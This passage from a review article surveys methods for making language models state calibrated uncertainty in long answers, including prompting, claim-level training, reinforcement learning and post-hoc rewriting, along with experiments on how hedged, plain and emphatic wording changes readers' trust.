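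Research on accuracy offers some possible explanations. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) proposes three reasons why longer answers contain more errors: early errors lead to later ones, the model has more text to keep track of, or it runs out of facts it knows well and moves on to ones it knows less well. Running out of well-known facts can't explain Yang and colleagues' gap, because their long questions asked for the same facts as the short ones. Having more text to keep track of could explain it, if a model loses track of the instruction to express uncertainty.

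*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that a run of errors made the next fact more likely to be wrong. Wording might carry over in a similar way. After three unhedged sentences about marovine, a fourth is a natural continuation, even if the model would have hedged that claim if asked about it alone. This would make the claims in a long answer sound alike even in a model that hedges well in short ones, but both studies measured accuracy, not hedging.

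## Can models be made to mark the confidence of each claim?

Asking a model to hedge when it is uncertain helps a little. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 or earlier on ten sets of questions. They measured faithfulness with cMFG, a score that gives equal weight to each level of confidence. The models' average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54 without a request to hedge, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best short request for each model and set of questions. They also tried twelve more elaborate prompts, including ones that gave the model a persona, promised it a reward or let it use filler words. The best of these added about 0.08 to a model's score.

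Their own method changes the system instruction, which the model reads before the user's question. The new instruction describes the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", a psychological term for the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, and gives examples of hedges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote twenty versions, which worked about equally well. Across the ten sets of questions, the new instruction raised average cMFG by up to 0.24 over a plain request to hedge.

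Liu and colleagues removed the description from the instruction and kept the examples to see which part mattered. The table shows cMFG on one set of short factual questions, using instructions that GPT-4o wrote.

| Model | Plain request | With examples of hedges | With examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
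| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues call the description crucial, but for three of the four models most of the gain came from the examples alone. The scores could also reflect a model hedging everything equally. A model that expressed 50% confidence in every claim would score about 0.75, which matches the highest score in the table, and they measured these instructions only by cMFG and accuracy. People preferred the resulting answers to those from the plain request in 83% of comparisons, so the hedges didn't put them off. But the answers were at most 250 tokens long, and the test doesn't show whether a model would hedge the right claims in a longer answer.

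When models are prompted to hedge in long answers, their hedges tend to be vague. *LoGU* found that models asked to express uncertainty in biographies often wrote that they had no detailed information about someone's early life. A reader can't tell from such a sentence that the date of birth in the next one is wrong.

### Rewarding text that helps a reader predict

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judged a paragraph by how well a reader could then answer a related question. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two steps.

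Llama first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged them into one paragraph that stated each claim with a confidence based on how often it had appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the merged paragraph would give both, with high confidence in the first and low confidence in the second. Training on the merged paragraphs taught Llama to write this way in a single attempt.

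Band and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its better-rewarded responses more likely. They paired each paragraph with a trivia question on its topic. A program standing in for the reader used the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one.

This rewards honest wording. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's top answer is right 60% of the time. If the wording makes the reader 60% confident in that answer, the average reward is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67. Wording that makes the reader 95% confident averages −1.23, because the penalty is large in the 40% of cases where the answer is wrong. Uninformative wording, which leaves the reader at 50%, averages −0.69.

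Band and colleagues then asked human readers to use the paragraphs to give probabilities for the answers to trivia questions, ignoring what they already knew. These readers' forecasts were about as accurate as those of people who read paragraphs from a version of the model trained only to be factual, but much better calibrated. The paragraphs also led readers to give a wide range of probabilities, so the model hadn't simply expressed its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim.

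The improvement carried over to school science and biomedical questions, and to biographies of 500 people, with a language model as the reader. None of these subjects were in the training data. For the biographies, Band and colleagues again found the stated confidence in each claim better calibrated than in the factual version. Accuracy also improved, though they think this was because the model made more claims that were correct but less precise.

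Such calibration can still miss errors, as in one of the biographies, of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne. The model gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for "teams like Ferrari and McLaren". He designed Ferrari's cars but never worked for McLaren, so a single number covers a true claim and a false one. The model also wrote that it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, though he was born in South Africa.

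Errors of this kind are easy to miss in training because the reward depends on one question per paragraph, so a paragraph with ten claims gets direct feedback on perhaps one or two. The calibration figures for biographies pool claims from all 500 people, so they don't show how well the wording ranks the claims about any one person.

### Training on individual claims

*LoGU* gives feedback on each claim. The model first writes a long answer. GPT-4o splits it into claims, checks them against retrieved passages and rewrites some of the false ones as expressions of uncertainty. For example, a false date of birth becomes "I am not sure when she was born". GPT-4o then joins the claims back into an answer.

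The method limits how much of each answer can express uncertainty. With a limit of 20%, an answer with 12 true claims can express uncertainty about at most 3 false claims, and it omits the rest. The method also makes a bad version of each answer, which expresses uncertainty about the true claims and states the false ones plainly.

Training first teaches the model to imitate the good versions. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then teaches it to prefer the good version to the original and the original to the bad one. In model-written biographies, this raised the share of firmly stated claims that were true from 38.8% to 65.4% for Mistral 7B and from 51.9% to 71.4% for Llama 3 8B.

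The second stage worked less well when Llama 3 8B learned from Mistral 7B's answers instead of its own, and 69.2% of the claims in its biographies were then true. This makes sense because the two models lack different facts, so a model that learns to hedge another model's mistakes will sometimes hedge claims it would get right.

LoGU's expressions of uncertainty don't distinguish degrees of uncertainty, and they usually replace the claim. A reader who would have accepted a date that is probably right gets no date. Similarly, "I am not sure whether marovine shortens colds" would leave out the one trial that found an effect.

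In *Think Through Uncertainty* (April 2026), the model instead writes a list of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Training first teaches the model to use this format and keep its claims relevant, then works on the numbers. Software checks each claim against web evidence, and Llama 3.3 70B corrects the numbers that don't fit, without changing the claims. The targets are above 0.8 for a supported claim, about 0.5 if the evidence is inconclusive, and close to 0 for an unsupported claim. Direct preference optimisation then teaches the model to prefer the corrected list to the original, and a final stage of reinforcement learning improves the claims without adjusting the numbers.

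One might expect a simpler method to work, with a single reward for answers that are both true and well calibrated. The paper tried this and explains why it failed. Its combined reward for an answer was the sum over all claims of

*z* + 1 − (*z* − *p*)² − 0.6

where *z* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, *p* is the stated confidence, and 0.6 is a fixed cost that discourages long lists of doubtful claims.

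Suppose the model writes two answers to the same question. The first has four true claims, each with a confidence of 0.5, and the second has two true claims at 0.9 and two false ones at 0.1. The second answer's confidences separate true claims from false ones perfectly, while the first answer's are useless. But the first answer gets a reward of 4 × 1.15 = 4.6, and the second gets 2 × 1.39 + 2 × 0.39 = 3.56. Because reinforcement learning compares whole answers, it makes everything in the first answer more likely, including the useless confidences.

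The problem grew during training because, as more of the claims became true, high confidence in every claim earned more reward. Eventually, about 95% of the numbers were above 0.9. Comparing two lists with identical claims avoids this because only the numbers differ. The table shows how well the numbers separated true from false claims at each stage, for Llama 3.1 8B on questions based on what people ask chatbots.

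| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before work on confidence | 0.605 |
| Combined reward for truth and confidence | 0.608–0.621 |
| Reward for the whole answer, confidence only | 0.602 |
| Preference pairs with the same claims | 0.648 |
| Preference pairs, then reward for true claims | 0.667 |

An AUROC of 0.667 is still modest, and the method didn't improve every result. In biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the calibration error was 18.9 percentage points, up from 12.4 for the original model's token probabilities. The paper attributes this to the original model's uniformly low confidence, which happened to match its low accuracy. That can't explain why the original model also had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.691 against 0.676.

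The system removes claims below a chosen confidence and prints a number beside each of the others, rather than hedging in ordinary prose. The numbers show confidence that each claim is true, as judged from web pages, not the strength of the evidence for it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show that marking confidence works much less well without feedback on each claim. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, but checked only the final result. They then measured how much the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong content rose when the model withheld or flagged what it was unsure of. It rose by 0.806 when the model withheld whole solutions, but by only 0.183 when it flagged single steps. That was still more than the 0.019 that Gemini 2.5 Pro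 achieved with single steps.

Wu and colleagues also tested the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which puts a confidence threshold in the question and sets a matching penalty for wrong answers. In early experiments the model hardly reacted to the threshold, and it declined to answer too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Asking the model to state its confidence *p* worked better, with a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. Under this rule, a model that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 0.3, and −0.27 if it states 0.9.

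### Matching the model's own confidence

Faithful uncertainty tuning, a method from Eikema and colleagues, uses only how consistent the model's own answers are, whereas the methods so far use outside information about which claims are true. It generates ten answers to each question and estimates confidence in each from how many of the others contradict it. It then picks the matching hedge from a table of nine, adds it to the answer, and trains the model on the result. Another model can work the hedge into the sentence, or a template can add a phrase such as "It is likely" at the end.

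Training models to hedge within the sentence worked better. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the cMFG of three models from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79, while simply asking them to hedge raised it only to 0.55–0.59. The largest model, OLMo 2 13B, scored almost as high on two other sets of trivia questions. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

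The trained model also produced sentences such as "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This may match the model's confidence exactly, because its other answers mostly named different people. But it is an odd answer to the question of who directed the film, because it presents the model's best guess as unlikely and names none of the alternatives.

At least 98% of the training answers had only one claim, and Yang and colleagues found that training on short answers carried over poorly to long ones.

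In 2026, Liu and colleagues, who also developed *MetaFaith*, used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Their model writes a confidence score beside each sentence, and most of the reward depends on how closely that score matches the agreement among its sampled answers. The new part, which they call metacognitive feedback, also has the model assess its own performance.

Suppose that half of the numbers in an answer are close enough to the measured confidence, but the model predicts that 80% are. Its prediction scores 1 − (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.91 for accuracy. If the answer is more faithful than the model's other attempts at the same question, training multiplies its advantage over them by 1 + 0.91 = 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. The multiplier doesn't apply to answers that are less faithful than average. Because it is nearly the same for a fair prediction as for a perfect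 one, some of the benefit may come simply from giving faithful answers almost double weight.

After this training, another model replaces the numbers with hedges. It edits the original answer using hedges suited to each sentence's score and information about the audience. A hospital and a school could therefore use different wording without retraining the model that supplied the scores.

The table compares the methods on ten sets of questions, including mathematics, science and unanswerable questions. cMFG* is the variant of cMFG that covers only the model's range of confidence.

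| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG* | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: cMFG* | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith instruction | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten with hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

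Metacognitive feedback made a large difference for Qwen3 8B and a moderate one for Llama. All the training questions came from PopQA, so the results on the other nine sets show that the skill carries over to new subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a MetaFaith instruction, scored 0.70 on the same tests, and GPT-5 scored 0.61.

A constant level of doubt can also score well on cMFG*. But on PopQA, Liu and colleagues found that the trained model's numbers followed its measured confidence at every level, including low confidence, where faithful uncertainty tuning did badly. Repeating the same hedge in every sentence couldn't produce that result. Human judges also preferred the rewritten answers to those from faithful uncertainty tuning in 95% to 98% of comparisons on helpfulness, variety and two other qualities.

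However, the scores apply to whole sentences, not single claims. The sentence about Amelia Earhart's nationality, profession and exact date of birth would get one score, and its hedge would make her nationality sound as doubtful as her date of birth.

### Changing the wording after the answer

Rewriting can also improve a model's answers without retraining the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) chooses hedges from a lexicon of rated phrases. One model inserts each hedge into a set of unverifiable statements, and a group of other models rates how confident the results sound. The lexicon records the average rating and how much the ratings vary. A writer who wanted to express about 70% confidence could then choose a phrase that raters consistently put near 70% over one that some put at 50% and others at 90%. The ratings come from language models, so human readers may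 disagree with them.

The system then estimates how confident the original answer sounds and corrects this number using past answers whose truth is known. The correction is

μ′ = σ(*w* × ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + *b*)

where μ is the original confidence, σ is the logistic function, and *w* and *b* come from the past answers. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and *b* is −0.8. A flat sentence with a confidence of 0.95 then gets 0.66, and another model rewrites it with a hedge whose meaning is close to 0.66.

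Used this way, the formula doesn't show readers which unhedged claim is weakest. All four sentences in the original marovine answer would start at about 0.95, so all four would end at 0.66 with similar hedges. Average calibration might improve a great deal, but the hedges would still be no better than chance at separating stronger claims from weaker ones within an answer. The system can also start from token probabilities or from agreement between repeated answers. These differ between claims, so the system would need to use one of them for long answers.

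On questions like those used for the correction, the paper reports improvements of up to 58% in calibration and up to 66% in what it calls faithfulness, across five models and three sets of questions. This faithfulness score measures how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer is true, so it gives little information about the model's own confidence.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make a claim less specific until it is safe to assert, instead of adding hedges. Their system asks the model the same question many times and groups the answers by meaning. Suppose that of 20 answers to "What is the largest US city?", nine are Los Angeles, six Chicago and five New York. The system starts with Los Angeles and adds similar answers until the group covers a required share of the total. If that share is 60%, adding New York is enough, because the two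 cities make up 70% of the answers. A language model then writes a statement that fits both cities but not Chicago, such as that the largest US city is on the coast.

The system chooses similar answers over frequent ones because similar answers are easier to describe together. For the year of Brexit, it would add 2019 to a group containing 2020 before it added 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. It also presents the group to the writing model as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes, because otherwise that model tends to identify the false answers and leave them out.

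To set the required share, the method tests different shares on questions with known answers and keeps those that hold the error rate below a chosen limit, with a stated probability. This guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, so any particular claim may still be false. Using this method, a model with 7 billion parameters made fewer false statements than GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions, by being less specific.

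"A coastal city" is true of New York, but it doesn't answer the question. Someone who wanted the name would probably have preferred "possibly Los Angeles, though it could be New York". Jiang and colleagues tested the method on claims from single questions. In a long answer, it would have to run for every claim.

Another kind of rewriting tells readers where a claim comes from. In May 2024, Google's search answers recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum. The answer matched its source but didn't show that what the model recalled might have contradicted it. The system in *Don't Pick a Winner* (October 2026) gives what the source states and, separately, what the model recalls, hedging the second. Before answering, the model writes down what it recalls about the question in six separate attempts. A small network then estimates how likely each recalled fact is to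 be true, partly from how many attempts produced it.

This helped most when the source was wrong and the model knew the answer. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 8.2% of such questions correctly with an ordinary prompt and 67.0% with its own notes. On the whole test, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was 45.3 points, compared with 29.4 for the best earlier method. On a separate test, the system beat two comparable methods by 12 and 26 points. The advantage disappeared when the model didn't know the answer.

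The hedges in this system reflect how useful a fact is as well as how likely it is to be true, because the training rewards useful facts more than side issues. The system gives a confidence of about 0.67 to a useful fact with a 50% chance of being true, but only 0.20 to a minor detail with the same chance. This may lead to better final answers, but a reader who takes the hedge as a probability will trust the useful fact too much.

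### Does this produce hedging everywhere?

A model trained to express doubt might express it everywhere, and readers would then lose facts it could have stated correctly. *LoGU* provides the most direct check, because it counts the correct and incorrect claims in long answers and tests whether each expression of uncertainty is justified. An expression counts as justified if it concerns a specific detail and the model gets that detail wrong when asked about it separately.

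The table shows results for Mistral 7B unchanged, with a plain request to express uncertainty, and after training. Some counts of correct claims are calculated from the published accuracy and number of errors.

| Long answers about | Correct claims: original, request, trained | Incorrect claims: original, request, trained | Unjustified or vague hedges: request, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.7, 17.2, 12.3 | 27.9, 22.3, 6.5 | 23%, 19% |
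| 38 general topics | 28.4, 14.2, 21.8 | 4.6, 1.9, 2.1 | 70%, 45% |
| Things users ask chatbots about | 20.8, 15.9, 18.9 | 8.3, 5.2, 3.5 | 51%, 38% |
| Ambiguous questions, not in training | 9.9, 4.8, 8.4 | 4.0, 1.7, 1.6 | 39%, 31% |

The objection is partly right. Even after training, up to 45% of the hedges were unjustified or too vague. Training also removed correct claims, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how accurate the model already was. In biographies, where most of its claims were false, training removed 21 incorrect claims and 5 correct ones per answer. On general topics, where 86% of its claims were already true, it removed fewer than 3 incorrect claims and almost 7 correct ones. Someone reading about drug interactions might still accept losing more correct claims than incorrect ones, but someone preparing for a quiz probably wouldn't.

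The plain request did worse in most respects. On general topics, it halved the number of correct claims, and 70% of its hedges were unjustified or vague. Training therefore reduced over-hedging compared with a prompt but didn't eliminate it. The trained model's hedges were also far from random. On general topics, 55% of them were justified, though only 14% of the original model's claims were false.

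Other long-answer training has had mixed effects on how many correct facts a model states. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on long answers, it correctly stated far fewer of the facts it knew. *Think Through Uncertainty* reports that its models covered about as many of the expected facts as the original model while making fewer errors. Users of these models can also raise or lower the confidence a claim needs to stay in the answer. A larger fixed penalty per claim during training made the models too cautious, so the balance between including facts and avoiding errors depends on choices that developers make.

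For short answers, lost accuracy is the main warning sign. Eikema and colleagues found that faithful uncertainty tuning lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points on trivia questions. In the later comparison by Liu and colleagues, which included mathematics and science, the same method lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by 17 points. Their own method avoided this only when they trained on questions where the model rated the match between its wording and its confidence as especially good or especially bad. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 23% while its faithfulness score (cMFG*) rose to 0.76, so a developer who checked only that score would have judged the training a success.

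How far these results apply to a long answer on a new subject depends on what each method's tests covered:

| Method | Tested on long factual answers | Tested outside its training subjects |
|---|---|---|
| MetaFaith instruction | No, at most 250 tokens | Needs no training; ten sets of questions |
| Linguistic calibration | Yes | Yes, science questions and biographies |
| LoGU | Yes | Yes, ambiguous questions |
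| Preference pairs for each claim | Yes | Separate test sets of a similar kind |
| Confidence in each step | No, mathematical solutions | Only for whole answers, on factual questions |
| Faithful uncertainty tuning | No | Yes, other trivia and, later, mathematics and science |
| Metacognitive feedback | No, but includes long mathematical solutions | Yes, nine other sets of questions |
| Hedges from a lexicon | No | Main results are for similar questions |
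| Less specific claims | No | Guarantee covers similar questions only |
| Separate source and memory | No | Yes, one external test |

Linguistic calibration and LoGU are the only methods that passed both kinds of test, and both used models from 2023 or 2024. Newer methods have the highest faithfulness scores, but nobody seems to have tried them on a biography or a medical summary with a dozen separate facts. Linguistic calibration gives degrees of confidence, which LoGU doesn't, but only LoGU counted how often the model hedged on facts it knew.

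Too many hedges can also make an answer less useful, even if each one is justified. In *LoGU*, people rated answers from versions of the model trained with different target shares of uncertain claims. They found answers with a 20% target the most helpful, ahead of the original answers, because they could see which important facts were missing. With a 60% target, the answers became less helpful and harder to read.

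## How do hedges change what readers believe?

A useful hedge lowers readers' trust in doubtful claims without greatly lowering their trust in sound ones. The simplest experiments on hedging give each answer a single level of confidence, so that researchers can trace a change in belief to the wording.

### How people read hedges and plain statements

Zhou and colleagues tested how people act on hedged, plain and emphatic answers by having 25 people play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. The questions asked for the capitals that players of an online quiz had found hardest. Each person saw 106 questions with only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the capital up later. They relied on nearly 90% of both the emphatic openings and the plain ones, such as "The answer is", but only about 10% of the hedged ones. Leaving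 out the hedge therefore had about the same effect as claiming to be certain. When the wording fell between certainty and doubt, some players relied on Marvin and others didn't.

These choices don't show how likely people thought Marvin was to be right, since someone who thinks 60% may make the same choice as someone who thinks 95%. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked 210 participants to read recorded conversations in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident the AI sounded and how likely it was to have picked the right piece. The AI's original replies, which rarely expressed doubt, averaged 86 for confidence and 78 for likelihood of being right. The marovine examples gave flat sentences a decisiveness of 1, which is higher than these readers would have rated them.

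Hedges lowered how confident a reply sounded much more than they lowered its rated chance of being right. When a wrong reply described the chosen piece, a hedge reduced its apparent confidence from 87 to 36, but its rated chance of being right fell only from 63 to 46. Participants could compare the description with the instruction, so they didn't depend on tone alone. A judge model that scores how confident a sentence sounds could therefore exaggerate how much a hedge changes a reader's belief.

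People's earlier experience with a system also affects how they respond to its wording. Zhou and colleagues ran three more games of 50 rounds, each with 25 new players, who found out after every round whether they had chosen well. Relying on Marvin earned a point if the answer was right and lost a point if it was wrong, while looking it up earned nothing. When Marvin hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, players averaged 97%. In the other two games, Marvin's wording was misleading in five of the first 20 rounds, and emphatic wrong answers had a more lasting effect than hedged right ones. After the emphatic wrong answers, players' average rose only from 76% in those 20 rounds to 86% in the last 30, although Marvin's hedges matched its errors by then. After the hedged right answers, it rose from 66% to 98%.

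The researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of the players to exclude people who weren't trying, which makes these scores look better. Real hedges are also much less reliable than Marvin's. In Sadi and colleagues' study of five open-weight models, 36% of the hedged answers were right.

### What models know and what readers think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old, and estimated each model's confidence from token probabilities. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

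| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

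In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and they came in three lengths. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. Their confidence was highest with the longest explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, lower with those of 24 to 34 words, and lowest with a bare nine-word statement of the answer and its hedge. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. When a chatbot hedges a guess, a long explanation could therefore cancel some of the doubt that the hedge creates.

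Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings for answers where the two happened to agree. In these ratings, readers' confidence was better calibrated than with the default explanations and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but nobody in the experiment used a system that hedged consistently, so the result doesn't reflect what people would learn from using one.

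Participants made better judgements about the model when its wording matched its confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when there is a way to check it, and participants mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

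Prompting a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its explanation. Asked about a moving cart that hits a second cart and sticks to it, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that both then have the same velocity. When told to express doubt, it added that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts stuck together. Some of the hedged explanations' effect on readers may therefore come from bad arguments rather than from the hedging.

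### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could check any source they liked. Most also saw a reply to each question from a fictional AI search engine. The replies were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were right. For one group, half the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, regardless of whether the reply was right.

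| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willing to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges, while the smaller effects of impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact phrasing matters. The evidence for this is weaker than these results suggest, because when they compared the two phrasings directly, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. Within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the reply it was attached to more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than the first-person hedge did (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

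The phrasing seemed to affect how people explained the hedges. About 52% of those who saw impersonal hedges attributed them to conflicting sources or a hard question, and 7% to the AI's limits. Among those who saw first-person hedges, the figures were 41% and 21%. This resembles the difference between "nobody knows" and "I don't know", although neither explanation was true here. A few participants had other explanations, such as that the AI wasn't allowed to give medical advice or was avoiding legal responsibility, and readers who see a hedge as a legal formality have little reason to check the answer.

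Hedges placed at random improved accuracy partly because people had been trusting an AI that was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. With a gain of 8.4 points and a loss of 3.0, such a hedge helps on average only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is 43%. These thresholds are rough because they are based on an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that random hedging would lower people's accuracy if the system were usually right.

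The other reason is that the hedges seem to have made people warier of the AI in general. Participants in the first-person group answered 75.7% of questions correctly when the reply was hedged and 73.6% when it wasn't, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on which replies were hedged, and a general warning about the system might have worked about as well.

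### Detail, emphasis and tone

In the studies of explanations, longer texts also tended to contain more content. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied detail and confidence separately. In the study, 304 people rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message from an AI. The message was hedged ("might"), plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). It gave either one source and one fact, or at least two of each plus statistics.

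Hedged messages moved beliefs towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points, plain ones by 15.6 and emphatic ones by 13.2. Plain messages, but not emphatic ones, were also more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides. The paper doesn't report a direct test of plain against emphatic wording, so the safest reading is that emphasis added nothing. That fits the trivia game, where people took plain statements as confident.

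The AI was always right about the factual claims, so hedging on them only slowed people's movement towards the truth. Across both kinds of claim, people moved away from the AI's position after 22.7% of hedged messages and 17.6% of plain ones. Wu and colleagues think expressions of doubt may lead people to reject the message rather than simply give it less weight.

More detailed messages moved readers' beliefs roughly 4 points further towards the AI's position. This could be a problem for answers that name the kind of evidence. A careful reader can see from "In one trial with 40 participants, marovine shortened colds" that the evidence is thin, but someone reading quickly might find the claim more convincing because it mentions a study and a number. The experiment didn't test this, because its detailed messages offered more support instead of describing weak support.

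Tone can also affect whether people notice faulty reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), each of 800 participants read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers removed a step from some explanations, added a contradiction or an invented detail to others, and also varied the tone. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and trust in the system barely changed.

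Those percentages appear to include explanations without any error, so a confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as hidden real mistakes. But Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for explanations with a missing step, which suggests people did miss more errors. Participants reported an error in only 39% of explanations with a missing step, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction. If people rarely notice a gap in an argument, they may be just as unlikely to notice that an answer about marovine never mentions blood thinners.

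### Hedges on the right answers and the wrong ones

Players in the trivia game did worse when Marvin hedged right answers, but the researchers had chosen where to put every hedge. Poelitz and colleagues used their puzzle conversations to compare hedges placed on the AI's errors with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. Participants decided whether to accept each placement of a puzzle piece or step in, for instance by asking the AI to check. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time, and most participants couldn't see which piece it had placed.

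One group read the original replies, and a second read replies with an added description of the chosen piece. The third and fourth groups read the replies with descriptions, some of them hedged. For the third group, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones, which requires already knowing the answers. For the fourth, they added a hedge whenever GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were spread at least about as widely as an even split between four pieces. A fifth group read the original replies but could see the board.

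| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| With description, hedges on actual errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| With description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original reply and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

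With the original replies, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. Descriptions with hedges on the actual errors helped them about as much as seeing the board. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty did significantly worse. Poelitz and colleagues write that such hedges can do more harm than good, but the difference from descriptions without hedges could be due to chance, so the results don't show a clear benefit or prove harm.

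These results also don't show that a model's uncertainty is useless for hedging. In the conversations chosen for this study, GPT-4.1's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.5, which means they were no better than chance at separating its right placements from its wrong ones. Of the 42 hedges they triggered, 29 (69%) fell on errors, but 64% of all placements were wrong. In effect, the experiment compared hedges placed exactly on the errors with hedges placed nearly at random. Hedges based on a better signal, such as the probes that predict errors in long answers, should perform somewhere in between. The participants were also judging recordings, and people working with the AI themselves might have asked more questions.

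When a hedge fell on a right placement, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%, although this figure comes from only 13 replies. The same words helped other participants catch errors, so a model that hedges more often doesn't necessarily inform its readers better. If someone asks only whether marovine lowers cholesterol, "I'm not sure" could put them off a treatment that fourteen trials support, while the same words about blood thinners might prevent harm.

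Hedging some replies could also make the others look safer than they are, but the evidence is mixed. When the hedges were based on the model's uncertainty, participants accepted 62% of the wrong placements that had no hedge, compared with 56% when no replies had hedges. But when only actual errors had hedges, acceptance of the remaining unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%.

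## Do readers notice and use differences in confidence within one answer?

To use the graded marovine answer, a reader has to notice four levels of support, match each to the right claim, and trust the cholesterol claim without trusting the one about the liver. Experiments in which each reply expresses a single level of confidence can't show whether people do this.

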